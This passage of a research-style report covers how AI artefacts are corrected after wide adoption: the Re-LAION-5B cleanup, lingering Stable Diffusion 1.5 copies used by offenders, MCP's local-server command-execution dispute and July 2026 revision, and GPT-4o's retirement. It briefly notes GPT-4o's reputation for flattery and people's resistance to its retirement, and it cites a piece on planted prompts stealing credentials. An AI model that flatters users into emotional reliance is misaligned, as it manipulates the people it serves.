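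On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which track abuse images, had provided about 16 million fingerprints of images and links, and Thiel had provided more. LAION compared them with fingerprints it had computed for its own dataset in early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links, about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. Nobody at LAION had to open the links to do this. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

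LAION then removed about 65 million more entries that its software rated as very likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. A stricter edition leaves out 176 million entries, including most adult material. To download either edition, users have to state where they work and agree to use it for research.

These large deletions also help people who hold the old dataset. A laboratory can update its copy without downloading the whole dataset again, by deleting every entry that is missing from the new list. Comparing the two does not reveal which few links led to illegal images, because almost all the missing entries are unrelated to abuse.

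LAION described 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to possible abuse images, and many of the links were probably dead by then. But the limit applies only to images its partners had on record by July 2024. LAION's fingerprints also match only identical files, so an altered copy of a known image could have passed that part of the check. The reissue fixed the known fault for anyone who uses the new list or cleans an old copy.

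LAION urged laboratories that had the old dataset to switch as soon as possible, but it could not make them. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the child-safety charity Thorn, describes what appeared to be another copy of LAION-5B still on Hugging Face after LAION had taken down its own. Thorn notified Hugging Face, and access to the copy ended after a moderation process.

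### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

*Stable Diffusion 1.5* is an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Runway released it in October 2022. The model built on Runway's work with a university research group in Munich and was trained with computing power from another company, Stability AI. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers started from the weights of version 1.2 and trained them for another 595,000 steps on a subset of LAION's data.

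In June 2023, before anyone had reported the child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that offenders were using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on that dataset, to produce new abuse images. The Stanford report that December recommended ending the distribution of image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months.

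The model's Hugging Face page disappeared around the end of August 2024, after two campaigners, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had contacted some of the organisations involved. A Hugging Face representative told them that the site had not removed the model. Thorn thought Runway had probably removed it but could not confirm this, and PetaPixel, citing TechCrunch, reported that Runway had. Thorn saw no similar removal at GitHub or at Civitai, another site for sharing models. It noted that such sites have a financial incentive to keep providing models, and that some companies said they did not know which models to remove.

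The removal caused some trouble for people whose software fetched files from Runway's page. Nair warned users of Diffusers, a software library for image models, that one way of loading models no longer worked unless they had already saved Stable Diffusion 1.5 locally. Everyone else could point the software to a different page for the settings it needed. *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (CaioXapelaum, 2024) proposed changing two lines to repair the sample code of a ByteDance model. Another user, aki0327, could no longer get the model for further training and asked for help on a forum. Someone replied with a link to another page with the same content.

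That page belongs to a volunteer account with a single member. In late April 2025, Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the account's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.31 million for a companion model that fills in missing parts of pictures. In early November, the figures were 2.36 million and 476,000. The site normally displays downloads over the previous month. These figures don't reliably show how many people are involved, since a program may download the same file many times. The fall may also be due more to newer models than to the removal. Still, the volunteer's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was apparently being downloaded over two million times a month more than a year after the original page disappeared.

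People had also begun to make derivatives of the copies. In August 2026 Hugging Face hosted a copy that its owner labelled as a mirror of the deprecated original, and a version that someone had converted from the volunteer's copy for use with a different software library. Another page on the site offered one component of the model and had 10 downloads in the previous month. Its link to the full licence terms still pointed to Runway's deleted page, much as had happened with MS-Celeb-1M five years before.

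After the removal, most dependents could easily switch to a copy hosted elsewhere because the model was identical. Easy switching normally helps a correction take effect, but here it helped people get around one. The removal most inconvenienced people who had relied on the official page, while offenders with a saved copy did not have to do anything. Thorn reported in November 2024 that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that others had trained further on adult sexual images were still the most popular means of making abuse images in the offender communities it studied.

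### Why clean data does not repair a trained model

A developer who trains a new model on Re-LAION-5B avoids the known abuse images, but this doesn't change Stable Diffusion 1.5. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model an example, measures the error in its output and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The changes from a huge number of examples accumulate in the same weights, so no separate part of the model corresponds to a particular image. Deleting an image's link from the dataset therefore doesn't make it possible to delete the image's effect on the model.

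Thorn points out that including abuse images in a model's training data changes the model's weights. Models of this type can also memorise individual images. People disagree about whether the weights then count as a copy of the training data, but the images have affected the weights in either case.

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on clean data. Every derivative would then need rebuilding too, because a fine-tuned model starts from the old weights. If a thousand people have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, each of them would have to choose between repeating their work on a rebuilt version and keeping what they have. Thorn recommends that hosting sites remove the model and its derivatives until someone has rebuilt them without the abuse images. But it says most of the derivatives offenders use come from hobbyists and informal groups, who have less of a reputation to protect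 than companies do. Unless a court or regulator steps in, it is hard to see what would make them rebuild their models.

A rebuilt model might still be able to make abuse images. Thorn explains that a model can acquire the ability from abuse images in its training data, or by combining what it has learned from adult sexual images and from ordinary pictures of children. Removing 2,236 links deals only with the abuse images. The stricter edition of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out most adult material, but anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the model on such material.

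The Stanford group and Thorn disagree somewhat about how much the abuse images in LAION-5B mattered. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images were probably making the models better at producing harmful output. Thorn thinks careful cleaning by the original developers would have had a limited effect on misuse, because so many people later trained the model on sexual images. If Thorn is right, the worst consequences came from what others built on the model, and a perfect dataset in 2022 would not have prevented most of them. Thorn still regards removing the images as an ethical imperative, whatever the model produces, because each one is a record of a child's abuse.

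### What the holder of a model's weights still lacks

*Project Greenhouse* represents a model's training as a graph to show what it takes to rebuild the model. The points are artefacts, such as datasets and weights, and the arrows are computations that make new artefacts from existing ones. Fine-tuning, for example, is an arrow from a model and a set of examples to a new model. Someone can rebuild a model independently only if they have the starting data and can repeat every computation between those data and the finished weights.

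Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained from version 1.2, which was trained on images downloaded from LAION's list, and hobbyists then built derivatives of version 1.5. LAION published its list, and the model card gives the starting weights, the selection of data and the number of training steps. Even so, anyone who relies on version 1.5 and wants a clean version would have to train version 1.2 again first. This would take a great deal of computing power, and because some of the images have probably disappeared from their old addresses, the result would be a similar model rather than the same one with the fault removed.

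Dependents know less about the training data of most open-weight models. LAION notes that the developers of models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma withhold their training data, their methods for assembling it, or both.

A company that uses one of these models may never learn that the training data were faulty. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and LAION uses this as an argument for open datasets. PetaPixel reports that Google confirmed using LAION data for the first version of Imagen, its image generator, so people could at least ask what the discovery meant for that model. If a developer has never named its training data, those who depend on its model can't tell from a dataset's withdrawal whether the model needs correcting.

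## The Model Context Protocol: changing a standard after wide adoption

Each copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was complete in itself, so the model could outlast its official page, but programs that use a protocol depend on one another. In 2026 there were two disputes over changing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. In the first, Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, declined to change a feature that a security firm considered dangerous. Three months later the protocol's maintainers made a much larger change, which was incompatible with earlier versions.

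### What the protocol does and who controls it

Without a shared standard, the developers of each AI assistant would have to write separate code to connect it to each calendar, database and design program. With MCP, somebody writes one program for each service, called a *server*, which offers the service's functions in a standard form. Each assistant contains an MCP *client*, which can list and call the functions of any server. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services then takes ten clients and fifty servers, instead of 500 separate pieces of code.

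A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the client reaches it over the web. A local server runs on the same computer as the assistant, which starts it as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through a channel called *stdio* (standard input and output). Most developers of clients and servers use an official software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol for them.

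Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. By its first anniversary it had thousands of active servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), and a public registry that opened that September had almost two thousand entries. Anthropic's competitors also adopted it. By April 2026, the programming tools that used MCP included Microsoft's VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the number of dependents must be far smaller than the number of downloads.

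Control of the protocol has gradually moved away from Anthropic. In July 2025 the project introduced a formal procedure for anyone to propose a change (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025 (Tiwari, *MCP 2026 Roadmap*, 2026). The Core Maintainers, who include MCP co-inventor David Soria Parra, now decide on changes, which Lead Maintainers can veto.

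### The dispute over local servers

To start a local server, an application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK passes it to the operating system without checking that the command starts an MCP server. This is harmless if the command comes from the computer's owner. But some applications let other people influence their settings, and those people may then be able to run their own programs on the computer.

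OX Security, which sells security software, published its findings on 15 April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) says OX Security's researchers had been raising the issue since November 2025, when Anthropic still owned the protocol. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the behaviour as a design decision in the official SDKs for every supported programming language. It reports more than 150 million downloads, over 200 open-source projects, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

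The largest figures are the least certain. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX found the 7,000 servers by scanning and extrapolated the 200,000 from them. The 150 million figure is a count of downloads, and many of the developers who made those downloads may never let a stranger influence a command. OX's evidence about particular products is stronger. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial services, and it listed ten products with vulnerabilities serious enough to be entered in the public catalogue of security flaws.

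OX says it repeatedly recommended a fix to Anthropic. By OX's account, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected", that the way the SDKs start local servers was a secure default, and that checking the input was the developer's responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* also relies on OX's report for Anthropic's position.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic refused because it did not think there was a fault to correct. The reasons OX attributes to Anthropic do not include compatibility with existing users, so it would be wrong to cite the refusal as an example of reliance lock-in.

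Outside opinion was divided. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". ARMO, another security vendor, accepted that the research was real but disputed that the problem was specific to MCP. It pointed out that programmers' computers have for years been full of settings files that can start other programs. Readers of a critical article on Hackaday disagreed along similar lines. One wrote that nobody would blame the web's protocol if an owner configured a web server to erase a disk. Another replied that web servers don't come set up that way and usually run with limited permissions.

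The Model Context Protocol project agrees with Anthropic on a closely related point. According to a copy of its security page, the project keeps a list of intentional behaviours that it does not count as vulnerabilities. One of the most common is an attack between an application and a local server that the application has started. But in OX's cases, the attacker is usually a third party who influences what the application starts.

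An application has to start a local server to use it, so the ability to start a program is hard to call a mistake. The criticism of the SDKs is about their defaults. OX found that the SDKs did not warn developers about unchecked commands, and the developers of many unrelated products then made much the same error. A safer default would probably have prevented some of these errors, even if each developer was responsible for their own.

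### How one choice becomes work for hundreds of projects

Every project that uses an SDK inherits the SDK's way of starting local servers. If the SDK's maintainers don't change this, each project has to find out about the risk, then write and test its own check. OX made more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects fixed. In its table of ten vulnerable products, three had a patch, one had a warning, and six were listed only as reported by OX.

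OX proposed that the SDKs should start only programs on an approved list, or only those named in a server's published description. A project would get this change only when its maintainers updated the SDK, so it would not "instantly" protect every project downstream, as OX claimed. Still, updating is usually much less work than designing a check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a central check takes 20 days to write and each of 200 projects needs one day to install it, for a total of 220 days. If each project instead spent five days on its own check, the total would be 1,000 days. But if the central check also blocked legitimate uses in 30 projects, and each needed 30 days to rework its software, the central fix would take 1,120 days, more than the separate checks. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many legitimate uses the central check would block, which OX's summary of its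 findings does not estimate.

OX's tests also suggest that an approved list would not be enough. Two of the products it examined, Flowise and Upsonic, already restricted which commands they would run, but OX got past both restrictions by using ordinary options of permitted commands. SDK maintainers could probably write a better list than most small projects could, but every project using the SDK would inherit any mistakes in it. Developers might also stop checking commands themselves because they believed the SDK did it.

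### What the July 2026 revision broke

On 28 July 2026 the project published version 2026-07-28 of the protocol, the successor to version 2025-11-25. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, a near-final version for testing, called it the largest revision since launch and acknowledged breaking changes, which meant that some existing software would have to change to use it.

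The main change affects remote servers. In the old version, a client began with a *handshake*, which established the protocol version and features that it and the server supported. The server then issued a session number, which the client attached to every later message. A popular service may run many copies of its server, and the copy that issued the number held the record of the conversation. The service therefore had to send each client back to the same copy or have all copies share their records.

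The revision removes the handshake and the session. Each message now carries the version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can handle it. An online shop's server that used to keep a customer's basket in the session now has to give the basket a number, which the AI model includes whenever it adds an item. Real Python (2026) explained that anyone who had built software to track clients between messages had to remove it.

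Some smaller changes could also break programs. A server that needs the user's confirmation can no longer hold a connection open while it waits. It has to return a question, and the client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. The project also redesigned Tasks, an experimental feature for long-running work, and moved it into an optional extension, so developers who had used the earlier form had to rewrite their code. The error code for a missing file changed too, which can break clients that check for the old one.

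The maintainers gave developers some time to prepare. They published their plan for the new design in December 2025 and fixed the text of the release candidate on 21 May, ten weeks before the final version. Test versions of the main SDKs followed about four weeks before the release. But Zuplo points out that the project removed the handshake and sessions without first marking them as deprecated. The maintainers wrote that a change this basic "needed a clean break" and that they did not intend such breaks to become the norm.

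### How old and new versions coexist

The maintainers could change the rules without cutting off existing users because the SDKs can handle both versions. The Model Context Protocol post on the test versions assured developers that nothing would stop working on 28 July, since publication did not switch anything off. What happens when two programs connect depends on which versions they support:

| | Server supports only the old version | Server supports both | Server supports only the new version |
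|---|---|---|---|
| Old client | Handshake, as before | Handshake, as before | No shared version |
| Updated client that can fall back | Client falls back to the handshake | New version | New version |

A server that uses version 2 of the Python SDK automatically responds to clients on both the old and new protocol versions. With the TypeScript SDK, the developer has to choose to offer the new protocol version, and the recommended component then handles both kinds of client. The TypeScript maintainers promised at least six months of further fixes for their old SDK, and the old Python SDK continues to receive critical fixes.

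This greatly reduces the early mover's disadvantage that Farrell and Saloner described, because an organisation that updates first can still communicate with everyone else. But somebody has to maintain the code for both versions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a server often has to support both because many organisations do not control every client that connects to their servers. It describes the upgrade as surprisingly simple for most users of one popular server library. Moving live traffic to the new server safely is harder.

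All four official SDKs in the project's top tier, for Python, TypeScript, Go and C#, supported the revision on the day its final version was announced, and the Rust SDK had a test version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By then developers were downloading the top-tier SDKs almost half a billion times a month. Cloudflare, which runs servers for other companies, also supported the new version immediately, but Anthropic said that support in its Claude products was still on its way. The Ruby SDK later joined the top tier with full support for the revision, according to the Model Context Protocol list of posts.

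The download count doesn't show how many servers have moved to the new version, since a server can have the SDK installed without offering that version. Neither the July announcement nor the project's roadmap of November 2026 gives a figure for migration, and the project acknowledged earlier that year that it had no shared system for measuring how people use the protocol. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan in late April that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. Repeating that scan and recording which version each service offers would give a partial answer, though it would miss local servers and those inside company networks.

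### Whether the revision touched the disputed behaviour

The revision apparently did not change how SDKs start local servers. Neither the May nor the July announcement lists such a change, and local servers continued to use stdio. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November 2026, includes a plan to replace the format of messages sent over stdio, but the application would still start the local server as a separate program. The SDKs' maintainers would have to rewrite much of their code for local servers anyway, so adding a check on what the SDKs start might take little extra work at that point, though the roadmap does not mention one.

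The revision weakens one possible explanation for the refusal in April, that MCP had become too widespread to change. If the maintainers could remove the handshake from a protocol with this many users, they could presumably have added a check to the SDKs. But the check may still have been harder to introduce, because it would have been less popular. Developers who ran remote servers had asked for the new design because it made their servers cheaper and more reliable to run, so they had their own reasons to do the work. A check on commands would mainly help people whose applications were already unsafe, and other developers would have to put up with any inconvenience.

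The revision addressed some security problems, but it also gave developers more to do. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis that the internet company Akamai published before the final release. Akamai expected the revision to remove several risks, including prompts that a server could send to users unasked. But information that used to stay in the session now passes through the client, where an attacker may be able to alter it. In the online shop example, a developer can no longer assume that whoever sends a basket's number owns the basket, and has to check each time. Kale likewise concludes that the new version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the computers that run their software.

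A server that supports both the old and new versions of the protocol has to guard against the weaknesses of both, at least until its operators stop accepting old clients.

### The twelve-month rule

The project adopted a deprecation policy along with the revision. Before that, it had no consistent procedure for retiring features. In March 2025 it added a feature that let a client send several requests in a single message, then removed it without warning that June. An older way of reaching remote servers had been officially deprecated for over a year with no end date. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that set out the policy, large users described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt".

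Under the policy, a feature is active, deprecated or removed. Anyone who wants to deprecate a feature must make a formal proposal showing that the feature has been replaced by something better, poses a risk that can't be fixed in place, or is hardly used. The proposal must also explain how users can move off the feature, and any replacement it names must already be in the protocol or be added in the version that deprecates the feature. The feature then stays for at least twelve months after that version is released. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove it but don't have to.

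The top-tier SDKs must mark a deprecated feature in their code so that developers' tools can flag it, and should issue a warning when a program uses it. This helps developers who never read the project's announcements, but not those who write their own implementation of the protocol. The proposal also notes that if an SDK supports only the latest version, a developer who rarely updates could go from a version before the deprecation to one after the removal without ever seeing a warning.

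The July 2026 revision deprecated an older way of registering clients and three core features. One of the three lets a client tell a server which folders it may use, another lets a server use the client's AI model, and the third sends log messages. According to the August Model Context Protocol roadmap, these deprecations were the first to follow the policy. The twelve months required by the policy end on 28 July 2027, but a removal can take effect only in a new version of the protocol. The November roadmap moved the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, which is too early for the removals, and the version after that is due in September 2027. These features will therefore last at least fourteen months after deprecation.

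The delay lets a company that uses one of the three core features plan when to switch to the replacement, knowing that the feature will not be removed before then. The maintainers chose twelve months to cover two six-month release cycles, one for the SDKs to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it. They can also point to a fixed date when users ask for more time.

The same delay keeps superseded features in use. With a release every six months, the maintainers will usually have to support the deprecated features of at least the last two releases. Under the policy, developers should not use these features in new software, but nothing stops them. The delay can also be extended. The proposal gave the older way of reaching remote servers only three more months, because its users had already had more than a year to switch. The July announcement gave it another year, by the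 end of which it will have been deprecated for more than two years.

The wait can drop to 90 days for a security fault if someone has published a formal warning about it or documented a real attack, and if no mitigation is possible while the feature stays in place. This exception would probably not have helped OX, because Anthropic held that developers could mitigate the risk by checking their input, and OX wanted a safeguard added rather than a feature removed. The policy also does not cover parts of the SDKs that are separate from the protocol. If a check on commands counts as one of these, the SDKs' maintainers could add it in any release, without waiting twelve months.

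Even the deprecation policy already has an outdated copy, in the PHP SDK's documentation. In May the project announced that removing a feature would take a second formal proposal, but the version it finally accepted requires a proposal only for the deprecation and leaves the removal to the Core Maintainers. The *Deprecation policy* page there, which applies the same twelve-month window to the SDK, still describes two separate proposals. A developer who relied on that page might expect another chance to object before a feature is removed.

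## GPT-4o: retiring a hosted model that others had built on

A company can keep using an old version of MCP for as long as its partners do, but the supplier of a hosted model can shut the model down for every customer on the same day. OpenAI has been retiring one such model, GPT-4o, in stages since August 2025. It reversed the first stage within days because users objected.

### Two removals from ChatGPT and a slower exit for developers

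OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for the next 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", since each account lost the old models when it received the new one. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Altman promising "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

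On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions (OpenAI, 2026).

Other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models over a network through an interface called an *API*. The API offered several versions of GPT-4o, each with its own end date. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, gave the October date below, and OpenAI had added the January date by November 2026.

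| Date | What ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT (back for all paying users by 12 August) | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for the second time | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that followed ChatGPT's | 3 months |
| 23 October 2026 | The May 2024 version in the API | 6 months |
| 14 January 2027 (due) | The August and November 2024 versions in the API | 3 months |

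OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, and its list gives no reason for the shorter notice. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice".

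### Attachment among individual users

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% expressed what Lai calls *relational attachment*, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend. About 13% expressed *instrumental dependency*, such as building the model into one's work, and 6.3% expressed both. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss of the model a huge blow.

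Many people also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The posts came from 381 accounts, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. The posts show what the protesters cared about, but they are little evidence about ChatGPT's other users.

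Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, looked at 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts expressed attachment. The second coder was GPT-5, the model that had just replaced GPT-4o. The English figure is higher than Lai's 27%, but the two studies defined attachment differently and Naito's sample was small.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o seems to have been the main reason for the August reversal. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that a backlash over the new model's colder persona had forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI later explained that some paying users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but also that some needed more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming to another model.

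Naito argues that attachment to a model shortens the period in which its supplier can still change it. In this case, attachment delayed the removal by about six months. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then it had adjusted its newer models in response to the complaints, and most people were using them.

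During those six months OpenAI could also replace the model in some conversations without removing it altogether. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A supplier can therefore correct some of what a hosted model does while still offering it. Users noticed, and Wu counted 5,746 posts that demanded an end to the switching or to other changes in the model's behaviour.

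### OpenAI's reasons for the retirement

In January 2026 OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because its newer models now had the improvements users had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. When it announced more API shutdowns in April, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

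The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. Only paying users had been able to choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT since August, so if OpenAI counted everyone, the share among those who had the choice was higher. If one user in twenty paid, for example, it would have been 2%. People also had to select GPT-4o because a newer model was the default. Even 0.1% can be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million users.

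OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, although the model had drawn plenty of criticism. It had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. VentureBeat describes one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. There have also been lawsuits related to the model. But OpenAI kept versions of GPT-4o in the API for many months afterwards, which it would probably not have done if it had thought the model urgently needed withdrawing.

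### Prompts written for one model

There is less evidence about organisations than about individual users, and it comes mostly from OpenAI's notice policy and posts on its developer forum. OpenAI says that notice periods give customers time to evaluate a replacement, test their software with it and switch to it. This suggests that customers' reliance influenced the longer schedule in the API, though those customers also pay for what they use, which is another reason not to cut them off early.

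Developers probably rely on a model most often through the *prompt*, the text that their software sends to the model with each request. Suppose an insurer uses GPT-4o to sort letters from customers. A developer writes an instruction, tests it on some old letters and finds that the model files complaints about prices under cancellations. The developer adds a sentence to correct this, then an example, then an instruction to answer in one word because the insurer's other software cannot handle anything longer. After a year the prompt contains dozens of these repairs, each made to fit the way GPT-4o behaves. A new model does not need some of the repairs, and others may cause errors that the old model never made.

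This can happen even if the new model is better overall. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 test letters, of which the old model sorts 900 correctly and the new one 930. The new model might correct 70 of the old model's mistakes but make 40 new ones. Staff who are used to the old model's mistakes are likely to miss the new ones, like the doctors in the hospital example. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before switching. Some will have to move their tests too, because OpenAI is closing its own testing service, Evals, on 30 November 2026, about six weeks before the last versions of GPT-4o end.

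Developers can avoid unannounced changes by using a dated version of a model, which stays fixed until its shutdown. But OpenAI never released a dated equivalent of the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, although it said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model. Developers who wanted the behaviour that ChatGPT's users had campaigned for lost it four days after those users did, and the versions due to last until January 2027 are older.

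### Whether the replacements were worse

Developers often report that a replacement does something worse. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum discussion of the April 2026 shutdowns, one developer wrote that the newer version of a speech model did not follow instructions properly, so the older version was still necessary. OpenAI scheduled the older version to end that July anyway. Such reports help other developers decide what to test, but they do not show how common the problem is.

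The best-known complaint about GPT-4o's retirement was that its successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, noted that its authors knew of no published study that had tested such claims. It concluded that the generations differed in something other than empathy. It suggests that research on attachment can explain the campaign as grief over a lost companion rather than a rational judgement about lost capability.

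That may be too simple. In Wu's study, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 28% said there was no equivalent alternative, while 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship. Also, even if a test finds two models equally empathetic on average, the second may not suit someone who has spent a year adapting to the first.

Researchers can depend on a model just as companies do. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. OpenAI is also due to shut that model down on 14 January 2027, and other researchers will then be unable to repeat the classification through the standard API. The figures are provisional, because Wu has so far compared only the classification of reasons with a human reader's, using one reader and a sample of 200 posts.

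### Fine-tuned models that end with their base

Besides writing prompts, some customers paid OpenAI to fine-tune a model on examples they supplied. The fine-tuned model stays on OpenAI's servers and shuts down on the same day as its base model, so the customer keeps only the examples. By contrast, hobbyists who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 could keep their versions when the official page disappeared.

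The customer can then train a different base model on the same examples. But the insurer might have chosen its examples to correct GPT-4o's mistakes, and a different model makes different ones. The insurer therefore has to test the new model, add examples where it fails, train it again and repeat the approval process. One developer on the forum urged OpenAI to keep the fine-tuned models "that many of us spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking".

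OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service that customers would need for this work. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned one. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027, eight days before the last GPT-4o shutdown. In July 2026 a developer listed the models that would remain after the shutdowns announced by then and marked four as open to fine-tuning: one version each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All four are now due to end on 14 January, so moving from one to another gains no time. The practical choices are to use a newer model with a longer prompt or go to another supplier. One developer said they would try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

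OpenAI has sometimes been more lenient. In September 2024 it shut down two versions of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept running the fine-tuned models that customers had made from them. Those fine-tuned models were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, about two years after their base models.

### Stored embeddings and the notice sent by mistake

In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a long list of models that it would shut down over the next three to six months. The list included *text-embedding-3-small*, which many developers used to search documents. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A company computes an embedding for each of its documents once and stores it. When a customer asks a question, the company computes an embedding for the question and finds the documents with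 the closest embeddings.

This works only if the same model produced both sets of numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to demonstrate the problem:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Document on refunds | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Document on opening hours | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| "How do I get my money back?" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |

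To compare two texts, the software multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the two results. With the old model, the question scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 against the document on refunds and 0.26 against the one on opening hours. The new model gives the same two scores if it has processed both the question and the documents. But if the company sends new questions to the new model and keeps the embeddings it stored from the old one, the scores swap, and a customer who wants a refund receives the document on opening hours.

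The company therefore has to recompute its whole collection before it can switch. It sends every document through the new model, stores the results next to the old ones, and moves customers' questions to the new set when it is complete. At 500 passages a second, 50 million passages would take about 28 hours. Adapting the software that uses the embeddings may take longer. For example, if the software treats any score above 0.7 as a match, someone has to find a new cut-off. If the company has deleted some of the original texts and kept only their embeddings, it cannot recompute those embeddings.

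It also cannot avoid the work by leaving its collection alone. The embeddings are stored on its own computers, but it needs the old model to process each new question, so they become useless for new searches once the supplier shuts that model down.

In the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, one developer said that switching would mean "re-embedding the entire history", and another called the model critical for their project. Someone then noticed that it had disappeared from OpenAI's online list, and people asked how they could be sure whether it was going away. OpenAI wrote that the deprecation email had been a mistake and that it was not deprecating the model, so anyone who had already started to switch had done so unnecessarily.

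Some of these developers might have been switching embedding models for the second time. OpenAI lists text-embedding-3-small as the recommended replacement for 16 earlier embedding models that it shut down in January 2024. One contributor to the thread said that a dozen open-source models now performed better at search than even OpenAI's larger embedding model. A developer starting a new project might well prefer one of those, but for an existing collection the improvement has to justify recomputing every embedding. Another developer, writing about the same email, argued that developers should get a year's notice before an embedding model is shut down.

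Google's customers have had similar trouble planning. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a developer reported that an email from Google told users to upgrade by the end of October 2025, an article gave January 2026, and a documentation page listed the model as stable with no retirement date.

### Requests to release the retired weights

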